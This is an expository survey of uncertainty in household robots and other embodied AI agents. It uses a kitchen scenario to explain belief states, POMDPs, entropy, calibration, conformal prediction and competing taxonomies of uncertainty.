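# Types of uncertainty in robots and other embodied AI agents that act alongside people, and how each is handled

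## What a robot can be unsure of, and how uncertainty is expressed

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses the physical world and acts in it through a body, as household robots and self-driving cars do. It nearly always acts on incomplete information. A camera captures only one side of an object, people leave unsaid what they take for granted, and a habit that suits one household can be wrong in another. Research on uncertainty in embodied agents covers how to detect and represent missing information, and what an agent should do while it is still missing.

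For a long time, robot safety meant physical safety, with no collisions, falls or excessive force. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that this is too narrow for a robot that takes open-ended instructions. A person who asks such a robot to clean the kitchen expects, without saying so, that it will not mix bleach with ammonia. Such robots have begun to enter homes. Frandino (2026) reported in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* on a San Francisco company that offers cleaning by humanoid robots.

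### Four questions in one kitchen

Suppose a home robot is working in an older person's kitchen. A visiting relative tells it to put the bowl in the microwave and then clear the table. Two bowls stand on the counter, one plastic and one metal. On the table are dirty plates, a packet of medicine, and an object behind a cereal box with only a curved white edge showing. The resident is in the next room and has asked to be left alone. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used the microwave request to introduce KnowNo, a planner that asks a person for help when it cannot narrow its options to one.

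The robot can't tell whether the white edge belongs to a cup, which should go to the sink, or to a hearing-aid case, which should not. This is perceptual uncertainty, which means not knowing what is present, where it is or what state it is in. Another camera angle would probably show which it is.

A robot faces semantic uncertainty when it does not know what a person's words refer to or require. It may see both bowls perfectly and still not know which one the relative meant.

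If the relative now adds "the metal one", the request is clear, but the robot should still hesitate because metal in a microwave can damage the oven or start a fire. Similarly, the medicine may be on the table so that the resident will notice it at the right time, in which case the robot should not tidy it away onto a shelf. Both examples involve contextual uncertainty, which means not knowing which facts, hazards or norms of the situation affect how a task should be done. Sinha and colleagues class such common-sense constraints as "semantic safety", although the uncertainty is about the household rather than the meaning of a word. Their example is serving peanuts to someone who has an allergy.

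Moral uncertainty is not knowing what ought to be done, even when the relevant facts are known. Suppose the robot knows that the resident's pills were due an hour ago, that the resident has not taken them, and that the resident was serious about wanting peace. It may still be unsure whether to go in with a reminder. Going in could protect the resident's health, but it would go against the resident's authority over their own room, and it is hard to see what further observation would decide the matter.

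Separating these questions matters because they have different remedies. A second look helps with the white edge but not with the word "bowl". The relative can explain which bowl they meant but may not know why the medicine is on the table. Two other kinds of uncertainty can arise alongside any of these. The robot may be unsure whether its grip will hold on a wet plate, which is competence uncertainty, and it may be unsure what the people around it want or are about to do. Engineers often sort uncertainty differently, into aleatoric (randomness that more data would not remove) and epistemic (missing knowledge that more data could supply).

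### The loop of sensing, planning and moving

Many current robots pass work back and forth between two learned models. A vision-language planner takes images and text and chooses the next step of a task in words, such as "pick up the plastic bowl". A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns images and an instruction directly into movements. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the VLA receives the current camera views, readings of the robot's own posture and a command, and it outputs a short sequence of motor actions.

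Google DeepMind (2026) releases the planner and the motor controller as separate products. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans tasks that last several minutes, while Gemini Robotics 2 controls the robot's movements. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu call the planner a "high-level brain" that leaves motor execution to whichever vision-language-action (VLA) model it is paired with.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such systems share. The planner takes the robot's camera images, the original instruction and a record of earlier steps, and writes a subgoal. The VLA then produces movements toward that subgoal until a stopping condition returns control to the planner. The condition can be a timer, a detector that checks whether the subgoal is complete, or the planner's own estimate of how long the movement will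 take. In simulated tabletop tasks, the planner's estimates did worst and the detector did consistently well, though it had access to the simulator's true state, which a real robot lacks. For a timer, the paper recommends four to eight seconds, because each call to the planner takes substantial computation and long gaps between calls made multi-step tasks run out of time.

The few seconds between planner calls can matter in a kitchen. If the resident walks in just after the planner has written "put the bowl in the microwave", only the VLA receives the new images until the next call, and the VLA doesn't choose subgoals. The planner also doesn't always use the images it receives. Hu and colleagues got better results when they gave the planner a written description of the scene along with the picture, even though a model had generated the description from that same picture. They tentatively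 suggest that vision-language models tend to ignore images as tasks get harder.

Some designs do not use a VLA. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the planner calls skills from a small ready-made library (walk there, pick, place, open a drawer), and each skill returns its outcome so that the planner can revise the next step. After exploring an unfamiliar kitchen, the humanoid used stored images as its memory to tidy the room and fetch medicine from a drawer outside its view. The planner chooses both the skill and its target, so if it guesses wrong about which object the person meant, the robot acts on the wrong one.

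### Belief states and POMDPs

A robot that commits to one interpretation of a scene can make basic mistakes. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a simulated household robot that sorts books. In some images, a book near the gripper looks as though the gripper already holds it, and a program that accepts only yes or no from the image may plan as if the robot had the book. The robot can instead represent its uncertainty as probabilities and use them in planning.

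A belief state is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible states of the world, given what it has observed and done. Suppose the robot thinks the white edge is equally likely to be a cup or a hearing-aid case. It leans to one side, and its recognition software returns "cup", which it does for 85% of cups and 15% of hearing-aid cases. Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by the chance of a "cup" reading from that object, giving 0.425 for the cup and 0.075 for the case, then rescales them to sum to one. The probability of a cup is now 0.85. A second "cup" reading raises it to 0.97.

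Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the general rule, which amounts to

$$b_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; P(z \mid y, a) \times \sum_{x} b_{\text{old}}(x)\, P(y \mid x, a)$$

where *x* is a possible state before the action *a*, *y* a possible state after it, and *z* the new observation. The sum carries the old belief through whatever the action may have changed, in case the robot has bumped the cereal box and moved the object. The factor in front of it favours the states that make the new observation likely, and the sign ∝ ("is proportional to") stands for the rescaling. The step from 0.85 to 0.97 rests on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that the two readings err independently. Two pictures from the same spot with the same glare probably share their mistakes, and a robot that counts them as separate evidence will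 end up too sure.

The states a robot treats as possible also need to be chosen carefully. In *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026), a robot searches for an object that someone has named. It assigns a probability to each candidate it has seen and to two other possibilities, that the object is present but not yet in view and that it is absent. Without these two, all the probability would go to objects the robot has already seen, and the most likely one could look like a good choice even when it is wrong. The robot may change its viewpoint, lift a cover, grasp, or defer.

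A robot can choose between such actions using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choosing actions when the true state is hidden. Lauri and colleagues define a POMDP by its possible states, actions and observations; the probability that an action leads from one state to another; the probability of each observation in each state; a reward for each action in each state; a discount on later rewards; and a starting belief. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

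A stock example is a puzzle called Tiger, in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Opening the treasure's door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. At even odds, opening a door yields −45 points on average. After one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door still yields −6.5 on average, so listening again is better. After two sounds from the left, opening that door yields about +6.7. The agent gives up points to listen because what it hears may change what it does next, so its designers don't need to write a separate rule telling it to be careful.

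The robot and the cereal box fit this pattern because leaning over takes a few seconds, while throwing away a hearing-aid case does much more harm. One difficulty is computation, since exact methods can handle problems of up to a few dozen states and larger ones need approximation, often by sampling possible futures. The other is that somebody has to choose the numbers for a kitchen, whereas they are given in Tiger. Deciding how many points to deduct for disturbing a person who wants to be alone is already part of the moral question.

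### Entropy and calibration

It is often useful to squeeze a whole set of probabilities into one figure for "how unsure". The usual figure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is the sum of each possibility's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed so that the total is never negative. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. If the robot is certain which bowl the relative meant, the entropy is 0. An even split between two bowls gives 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives about 0.47 bits. Senanayake (2024) points out in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* that entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on the outcomes themselves. An even split between two identical plastic bowls therefore has the same entropy as an even split between a plastic bowl and a metal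 one, even though only the metal bowl could cause a fire.

Entropy is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it. A planner is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a calibrated planner is right in about 80% of the cases where it gives 0.8. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a planner gives 0.9 in sixty cases and is right in 70% of them, and gives 0.6 in forty cases and is right in 60% of those, the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12.

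A low calibration error is useful but not enough on its own. A planner that assigns 0.7 confidence to every decision and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell risky requests from safe ones. Calibration also tends to worsen on unfamiliar data. Senanayake cites a comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which several methods' uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved away from the training data.

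### Conformal prediction step by step

One classical way to estimate uncertainty is to train many copies of a model and see where they disagree, but Sinha and colleagues consider this computationally infeasible for today's large pretrained models. They call for more work on methods that can be applied to an already trained model and assume little about it. The main example is conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to build a set of possible answers for each new case, so that the sets contain the right answer a chosen fraction of the time.

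Suppose the planner divides its confidence about the bowl request among three options: the plastic bowl, the metal bowl, and something else.

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits the model's output. A simple choice, which Ren and colleagues also make, is one minus the model's confidence in that answer.
2. Collect past cases that played no part in training and for which someone has supplied the right answer. Compute the score of the right answer in each. Nine earlier requests might give 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. The 0.05 comes from a request where the planner had 0.95 confidence in the right step, and the 0.80 from one where it had only 0.20.
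3. Choose a tolerable error rate, here 20%, and find the cut-off. With *n* past cases and error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α) in the sorted list, rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.55.
4. In the new case, keep every option whose score is at most 0.55. That means every option with a confidence of at least 0.45.

The robot then acts if exactly one option remains and asks a person otherwise.

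| Confidence (plastic / metal / something else) | Options kept | Robot's response | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 / 0.30 / 0.08 | plastic | acts | 1.24 bits |
| 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.06 | plastic, metal | asks | 1.27 bits |
| 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | none | asks | 1.56 bits |

The top two rows have almost the same entropy, yet the robot acts in one and asks in the other. Entropy measures the spread over all the options together, while the cut-off applies to each option separately. A robot that asked whenever entropy passed a set threshold would have trouble telling these two cases apart.

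The set in the bottom row is empty because the planner has spread its confidence so evenly that no option reaches 0.45. An empty set cannot contain the right answer, so it counts towards the 20% of permitted misses. It is as good a reason for the robot to stop and ask as a long list would be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes another score, which adds options from most to least likely until their total confidence is high enough, with a small adjustment that rules out empty sets.

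Why does the eighth score do the job? *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) puts the argument in terms of ranks. Add the new case's score, still unknown, to the nine old ones. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It lies at or below the old eighth score exactly when it takes one of the lowest eight places, and the chance of that is eight in ten. The technical condition is exchangeability: any ordering of the ten cases is as probable as any other. In general, if no two scores tie,

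$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{right answer is in the set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the lower bound holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly, and even for a small sample. However, a bad planner produces sets too large to be useful. Even scores made of random noise satisfy the bound, but a robot that relied on them would ask for help all the time.

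Stricter targets also make the robot ask more often. At an error rate of 10%, the cut-off for the nine cases above is the ninth score, 0.80, so the robot keeps every option with at least 0.20 confidence and asks in all three rows of the table. At 5%, the formula requires a tenth score, which does not exist, so the only safe set is the one that contains every option.

### What the guarantee covers

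The guarantee covers how often the sets contain the right answer over cases like the past ones, so it doesn't ensure that the robot has the right bowl now. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups, one making up 90% of cases and the other 10%. If the sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, the overall rate is still a valid 90%. In a home, the large group might be requests about dishes and the small one requests that involve medicine. A guarantee for every individual kind of case would be much stronger, but no method can provide it in full generality.

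An 80% guarantee applies across all requests, so the robot may be right less than 80% of the time when only one option survives and it acts without asking. If it acts in fifty of a hundred requests and asks in the other fifty, all twenty permitted misses could fall among the fifty in which it acts, and it would be wrong in 40% of them. Developers can test for this by measuring the hit rate separately for sets of each size, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend.

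Nine past cases are also very few. The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine cases a household might have collected, but the household has only one such set. For a single set, the long-run rate follows a Beta(*n* + 1 − *l*, *l*) distribution, where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. Here that is Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.8 but leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the true long-run rate is below 70%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about a thousand cases, which usually keeps the rate between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

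The rank argument fails when the new case is not of the same kind as the old ones, and homes change all the time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not strictly hold once a robot is at work, because of altered surroundings, different behaviour by the operator, worn hardware and drifting sensors. One response is to add a safety margin to the cut-off. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a version of this that stays valid for any shift up to a stated size. With a margin of 0.20, the cut-off in the kitchen would rise from 0.55 to 0.75, and the robot would again ask in every row of the table. However, someone has to choose the size in advance, and a new resident with new habits may well cause a larger shift.

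For Ren and colleagues, having the right option in the planner's set leads to a completed task only if the text given to the planner describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen action, and the person answering its questions does so faithfully. If the camera misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic, the first condition fails, however well the planner handles the wording.

Conformal prediction also needs past cases labelled with the right answers, which are easier to get for some of the four questions than for others. A person can lift the cereal box to see what was behind it, and the relative can say which bowl they meant. Labelling whether the medicine should have stayed on the table is harder, because the answer depends on routines that a stranger labelling the data would not know. When the resident wants to be left alone but hasn't taken the pills, two thoughtful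 people may give opposite labels, and a cut-off computed from either person's labels would reproduce that person's view at the chosen rate.

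## How robotics classifies uncertainty

Robotics has many schemes for classifying uncertainty, but few start from the questions a robot faces in a setting such as a kitchen. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) reviews schemes for cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls a physical process. Some schemes classify uncertainty by its location in the system, others by its source, what it concerns or when it arises. One lists 26 separate sources. A scheme that helps an engineer find faults at the design stage may be of little use to a robot deciding whether to look again or ask a person.

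### Randomness and missing knowledge

The most widely used division is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a robot measures the same distance ten times and gets ten slightly different readings, the spread is aleatoric. If it has never seen a hearing-aid case, its uncertainty about one is epistemic, and training it on pictures of them should reduce that uncertainty. Senanayake calls aleatoric uncertainty "known unknowns" and epistemic uncertainty "unknown unknowns". The second label is a little misleading, since a robot that can estimate its epistemic uncertainty can detect that it lacks information.

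Engineers often measure the two parts by putting the same question to several models, or to several versions of one model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula, which amounts to

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \text{average of } H(p_m) \;+\; I$$

where $p_m$ stands for the probabilities that model *m* gives, $\bar p$ for their average over all the models, and *H* for entropy. The average of the models' own entropies counts as aleatoric. The remainder, *I*, is called mutual information. It measures how far the models disagree, and it counts as epistemic.

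Suppose two equally trusted models estimate the probability that the white edge behind the cereal box belongs to a cup. If both give 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from the models' disagreement, which suggests that further learning could reduce this part of the uncertainty. If a robot runs only one trained model, there is no disagreement to measure. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula then gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero and attributes all of the robot's ignorance to chance.

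### Disputes over the division

Researchers do not agree on what "epistemic" means even in very simple cases. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner with only two hypotheses left, one on which the answer is certainly yes and one on which it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses remaining. Other researchers measure it by distance from the training data, so they could not assess it in this example without knowing what the data were.

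Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, who compared many estimation methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. A robot can't use such closely correlated estimates to decide which of two actions to take.

For robots, Kirchhof and colleagues' most important objection to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic concerns agents that can ask questions. When a person asks for "the bowl" and two bowls are on the counter, the robot can't tell from the words alone which one is meant, however good its model is, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the robot can ask, and the answer removes the uncertainty, which makes it look epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label depends on which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. They propose a separate category, underspecification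 uncertainty, for cases where the user has not given all the information or fully defined the task. Lin and colleagues defend the old division because the two types call for different actions. Yet their table lists an underspecified instruction under aleatoric uncertainty, which they define as irreducible, and recommends asking for clarification, which would reduce it.

Robots raise the same difficulty even without conversation, because they can move. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict the usual definition. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss determines every outcome in one region and has no influence in a second region, where all the training data are collected. The uncertainty about the first region is one bit. The formula above classes all of it as epistemic, yet no amount of further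 training data from the second region reduces it, while a single observation from the first region removes it.

The white edge is an everyday example of this. More photographs from the front of the cereal box would not show what is behind it, but one from the side probably would. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only a different source of data can reduce. In Young's view, reading "reducible" in the old definition as "reducible in principle, by some data" makes reducibility depend on which data one can collect. Young also argues that systems which respond to high epistemic uncertainty by gathering more samples assume that more of the same kind of data will help. This assumption leads a robot to keep observing from the same spot.

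Defenders of the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have replied mainly to the finding that estimates of the two are almost perfectly correlated. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a model on separate targets, prediction error for epistemic uncertainty and persistent disagreement over labels for aleatoric. This substantially reduced the correlation across five benchmarks. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.048 in object tracking on video. These results show that near-perfect correlation is avoidable, but they don't answer Young's point, because two estimates can be independent without either one showing what a robot could do to reduce its doubt. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric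 Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that its aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement only where the data included labels recording that disagreement, and few households will have such labels.

Others keep the terms but claim less for them. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) accepts that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a chosen model. For example, a coin toss is random in one model and predictable in another that includes the physics of the throw. Even Kirchhof and colleagues grant that the terms remain useful in training, particularly for choosing which new examples to collect, as long as authors say which definition they are using.

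*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts instead from the decision to be made and the loss that follows from each mistake. It defines an agent's uncertainty as the loss the agent should expect when it takes the best action given its current beliefs. Suppose the robot must pick one of two bowls, each equally likely to be the right one. If both are the same kind of plastic, a wrong choice causes no loss and the uncertainty is zero. If one is metal and a wrong choice loses 10 points, the uncertainty is 5. Entropy is the same in both cases. However, someone has to set the losses, which is hardest where health and privacy conflict.

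### Sources inside and outside the robot

Senanayake sorts uncertainty in embodied agents by where it comes from, and names five sources.

- Physical limitations are errors in sensors, motors and human input. A self-driving car may misjudge where a pedestrian is because its laser range-finder and its satellite positioning are both slightly off.
- Model limitations arise when a robot has to run a small or compressed model because its hardware is limited and it must respond in real time.
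- Partial observability covers blocked views, fog, darkness and clutter.
- Environment dynamics means that things and people move.
- Domain shift means that the robot meets situations its training did not cover, as when a car trained only in Arizona meets snow in Boston.

Some of these sources lie within the robot and others outside it. Partial observability can be either, since a poor camera or a change in the surroundings can cause it. The list is useful to someone choosing hardware or training data, but it gives the robot less guidance, because one source can produce very different questions. Senanayake puts human intentions under partial observability, so the object hidden behind the cereal box and the relative's unstated choice of bowl fall under the same heading. Errors in the preferences people give a robot come under physical limitations, along with worn motors.

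*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classifies uncertainty by the stage of processing at which it arises. Perception uncertainty concerns whether the model has recognised and located the objects in view. Decision uncertainty concerns whether the resulting plan meets the requirements of the task, which the paper writes as rules in formal logic. This split suits a robot whose components an engineer can repair separately. However, decision uncertainty is a very broad category. A plan to microwave a bowl might fail because the planner chose the wrong bowl, ignored the danger of metal, or put the steps in the wrong order. The classification also cannot express doubt about whether the rules are the right ones, because they come from outside.

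### Uncertainty, vagueness and ambiguity

In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) think that robotics has confused three ideas that dictionaries distinguish. They define uncertainty as incomplete knowledge, vagueness as a concept's lack of definite boundaries, and ambiguity as an expression's having two or more distinct interpretations. A robot is uncertain if it is told to fetch a toy car from under a table but can't see one there. "Pick up the apple" is ambiguous if there are several apples, and "clean this table thoroughly" is vague. The three can combine, as in "move closer to the table" when the room has several tables and nobody has said how close.

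Their leading example of the confusion is Senanayake's sentence "Uncertainty, also known as ambiguity, stems from the stochasticity of the world". The criticism is fair, because a robot with a worn wrist motor is unsure where its hand will end up even though there is no expression for anyone to interpret. The rest of Senanayake's account is largely unaffected, since none of the five sources depends on equating the two words. Senanayake also calls randomness a "comfort term" for what people cannot or do not care to model, which is close to what critics of the aleatoric label argue.

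Sun and colleagues' own scheme has a similar problem. Ambiguity and vagueness are properties of words or concepts, while uncertainty is a state of the robot. A robot that hears "the apple" and sees two apples does not know which one the speaker meant, so by their definition it is also uncertain. A badly designed robot might hear the same ambiguous sentence and grab the nearest apple without ever being uncertain. Their subtypes also overlap, since they say that one form of vagueness "aligns with epistemic uncertainty" and count speech misheard through background noise as a form of ambiguity. It seems clearer to treat ambiguity and vagueness as two causes of semantic uncertainty, and a misheard word as a failure of perception.

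### UncerTax and ethical implications

UncerTax is a much larger catalogue, meant to help engineers find uncertainties while designing a robot. Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues built it from a survey of practitioners and from language-model output that practitioners checked (*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*, 2026). The practitioners worked with four industrial systems: a fleet of mobile robots, an arm that takes laptops apart, a factory robot that shares its space with people, and a research ship. The entries are grouped under five aspects: how people identify uncertainty, where it comes from, its impacts, ways of mitigating it, and particular cases.

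Sartaj and colleagues then classify each entry on twelve dimensions: its nature (such as static or dynamic), its type (aleatoric or epistemic), the stage of the robot's life cycle, its duration, where it occurs, whether its source is internal or external, its scope, its risk, the qualities it affects, how it spreads, the character of the data, and its ethical implications. For example, they class a sensor's stated tolerance of half a millimetre as static and epistemic, present from the design stage, long-term, located in the hardware, internal, local and low in risk. It affects safety and reliability, does not spread to other parts, and comes with precise data. Its ethical implication is transparency, because the maker ought to disclose the tolerance.

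*UncerTax*, the full taxonomy published by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, describes the last dimension as "considerations for trust, transparency, bias, and fairness". Its example is a robot that wrongly prioritises some users because of biased training data. The uncertainty there is about the data, and unfairness is a possible result. The individual labels follow the same pattern. Sensor noise has the label "fairness", and a blocked laser sensor has "privacy". None of the 67 entries concerns moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about what ought to be done. The closest is "deviation from the goal", which assumes that the goal was right.

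The labels also depend a good deal on judgement. The paper classes intuition, one way of finding uncertainty, as epistemic, while the online version classes it as "other". The website describes a thirteenth dimension, the approach to resolving an uncertainty, but gives none of the entries a value for it. When 16 practitioners tried a design tool based on the taxonomy, they gave their lowest average rating, 3.38 out of 5, to the feature that used taxonomy categories to refine an answer. Some had trouble working out which category applied.

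### Where moral uncertainty would go

The closest match is in Fraunhofer's overview, *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, which classifies uncertainty by type, degree, time of emergence and position in the system (environment, models, functions, goals or resources). *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* explains that goal uncertainty arises when a goal is imprecise, when several goals interact in ways nobody noticed, or when goals change later. The case of the unreminded resident partly fits, because protecting the person's health and leaving them alone are two goals that interact. But the overview assumes that people set the goals in advance, and it treats conflicts between goals as faults in the specification. It does not cover cases where the people writing the specification are unsure how much each goal should count.

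The table shows where each of the four kinds would fall, but only roughly, because nobody designed these schemes with them in mind.

| What the scheme sorts by | Perceptual | Semantic | Contextual | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness or missing knowledge | Either | Disputed once the robot can ask | Mostly epistemic | No clear place |
| Five sources | Partial observability; physical limitations | Partial observability, as a hidden intention | Domain shift, in part | None |
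| Perception or decision | Perception | Decision, indirectly | Decision, if a rule covers the case | None |
| Uncertainty, vagueness or ambiguity | Uncertainty | Ambiguity; vagueness | Uncertainty | None |
| Twelve dimensions (UncerTax) | Entries such as sensor noise | Unclear tasks and user input | Environment | None; ethics appears as an effect |
| Position in the system | Functions | Goals, if imprecise | Environment | Goals, if they conflict |

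People who believe that moral questions have true answers could call moral uncertainty epistemic, since it would be ignorance of those answers, but the label would be of little use to engineers. They care about epistemic uncertainty because they can reduce it by collecting data, and no one knows what data would show whether the robot should disturb the resident.

Other recent lists leave the same gap. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) lists four challenges from a workshop: imperfect perception, unpredictable people, changing environments, and unexpected effects when a robot's modules interact. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark on when robots should decline to answer, comes closer to questions of value. It includes a category called preference dependence, with the example of whether a painting is beautiful, where the robot should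 abstain. Abstaining is harder in the case of the pills, because a robot that does nothing has in effect decided not to remind the resident.

### The argument for separating kinds

The case for keeping kinds of uncertainty apart has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One kind can remain when another is fully resolved.
2. What resolves one kind often does nothing for another.
3. So a single confidence score hides what the robot should do.

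A robot can see both bowls clearly and still not know which one the relative meant. Bhatt and colleagues likewise note that decision uncertainty can persist when perception is perfect. Conversely, if the relative says "take the cup behind the cereal box to the sink", the meaning is plain, but the robot may be unsure whether the white edge belongs to a cup.

Moral uncertainty is the hardest case because much of it is probably factual uncertainty that nobody has finished investigating, and a sceptic can argue that all of it is. When a resident misses a dose, the robot may not know how dangerous that is or whether the resident skipped the pills on purpose. Suppose it learns that the danger is small but real and that the resident knows about it. Two conscientious carers could still disagree about whether to knock, so answering the factual questions reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

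The kinds of uncertainty are distinct, but one can lead to another, and some cases involve two at once. Suppose the robot can see one bowl and suspects that a second is behind the cereal box. Until it looks, it can't tell whether "the bowl" is ambiguous. Perceptual uncertainty has caused semantic uncertainty, and looking may resolve both. The medicine on the table also involves two kinds. The robot doesn't know whether the relative meant "Clear the table" to include the medicine, or whether the household keeps the packet there as a reminder. Resolving the first uncertainty may not resolve the second, because the relative may confirm that the instruction covered everything and still not know about the reminder.

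Different kinds of uncertainty often need different remedies. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes an incomplete view from an instruction that does not state what the user wants. A better camera angle can help the robot ask a better question, but it can't supply a missing preference. A second look may still clarify an instruction, for example if the person is holding the lid of the bowl they mean. A person can also answer a perceptual question, for example by telling the robot that a white object is a hearing-aid case. Asking works for many kinds of uncertainty, but a robot can't rely on it for all of them because people tire of answering and don't always know the answer.

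The same confidence score can reflect different kinds of uncertainty, which call for different responses. Suppose a robot has 0.5 confidence in the step "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". If the light is too dim to tell plastic from metal, it should turn on a lamp. If the light is good but it doesn't know which bowl the person meant, it should ask. If it knows which bowl the person meant but doubts that this plastic is safe in a microwave, it should look for a mark on the base.

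*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) provides some experimental support for measuring different types of uncertainty separately. Language-model agents reported two numbers instead of one: confidence in the next action, and uncertainty about whether the request was complete. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, half of them missing a necessary detail, Matsnev scored how well the agents' questions matched the tasks that needed them. Averaged over five models, the score was 73% higher than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with a single number that the agent could also recall at later steps. However, the new method also forced a question whenever uncertainty about the request passed a threshold, and some of the gain may come from that rule.

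A more basic objection is that a well-designed agent does not need to label its uncertainty. *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (2026), another position paper, argues that the part of a system that directs its models and tools should assign probabilities to whatever matters to the task and choose actions by their expected value. A robot built this way would calculate the expected benefit of the lamp, the question and the mark on the base, and pick the best, without classifying any uncertainty as "semantic". This objection supports the conclusion about single scores, because such a robot has to keep the bowl's material and the relative's wish as separate unknowns. It does challenge the need for named kinds while the robot is running. Designers would still need them to decide which unknowns to include, and a designer who never thinks of household routines will leave out the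 reminder. The objection is also somewhat theoretical for now, since Lin and colleagues found no agent in the literature they reviewed that works this way throughout.

The argument also doesn't show that four is the right number of kinds. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, sorts them by what the robot should do. It groups doubt about which object a person means with doubt about which place, because the robot needs to ask in both cases. By that standard, a distinction is worth drawing only if it changes the robot's response. *AmbiK* still separates safety from other common-sense knowledge, because safety mistakes are more dangerous and people mind obvious questions about safety less. The robot might word its questions about the metal bowl and the right pan for an omelette in much the same way, but it should ask about the bowl at a much lower level of doubt.

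## Perceptual uncertainty: what is there

Perceptual uncertainty is uncertainty about what is around a robot and what state those things are in. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which describes a planner for robots that travel to objects people name, attributes this uncertainty to one cause, the robot's partial view of its surroundings.

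Sensor noise makes repeated readings of the same thing differ. Averaging helps if the errors are random, but a badly calibrated sensor errs in the same direction every time, so the average is wrong too. Poor light makes camera images less reliable even when nothing blocks the view. A lamp can help, and so can a laser range-finder, which supplies its own light.

Occlusion means something blocks the view, so more readings from the same place reveal little. Senanayake gives the example of a Mars rover that cannot see the ground behind a boulder. If its map holds only one height for each spot, the rover may plan as though the hidden ground were flat. If the map also holds a variance, which measures how far the estimate may be from the true height, the rover can allow for a pit two metres deep.

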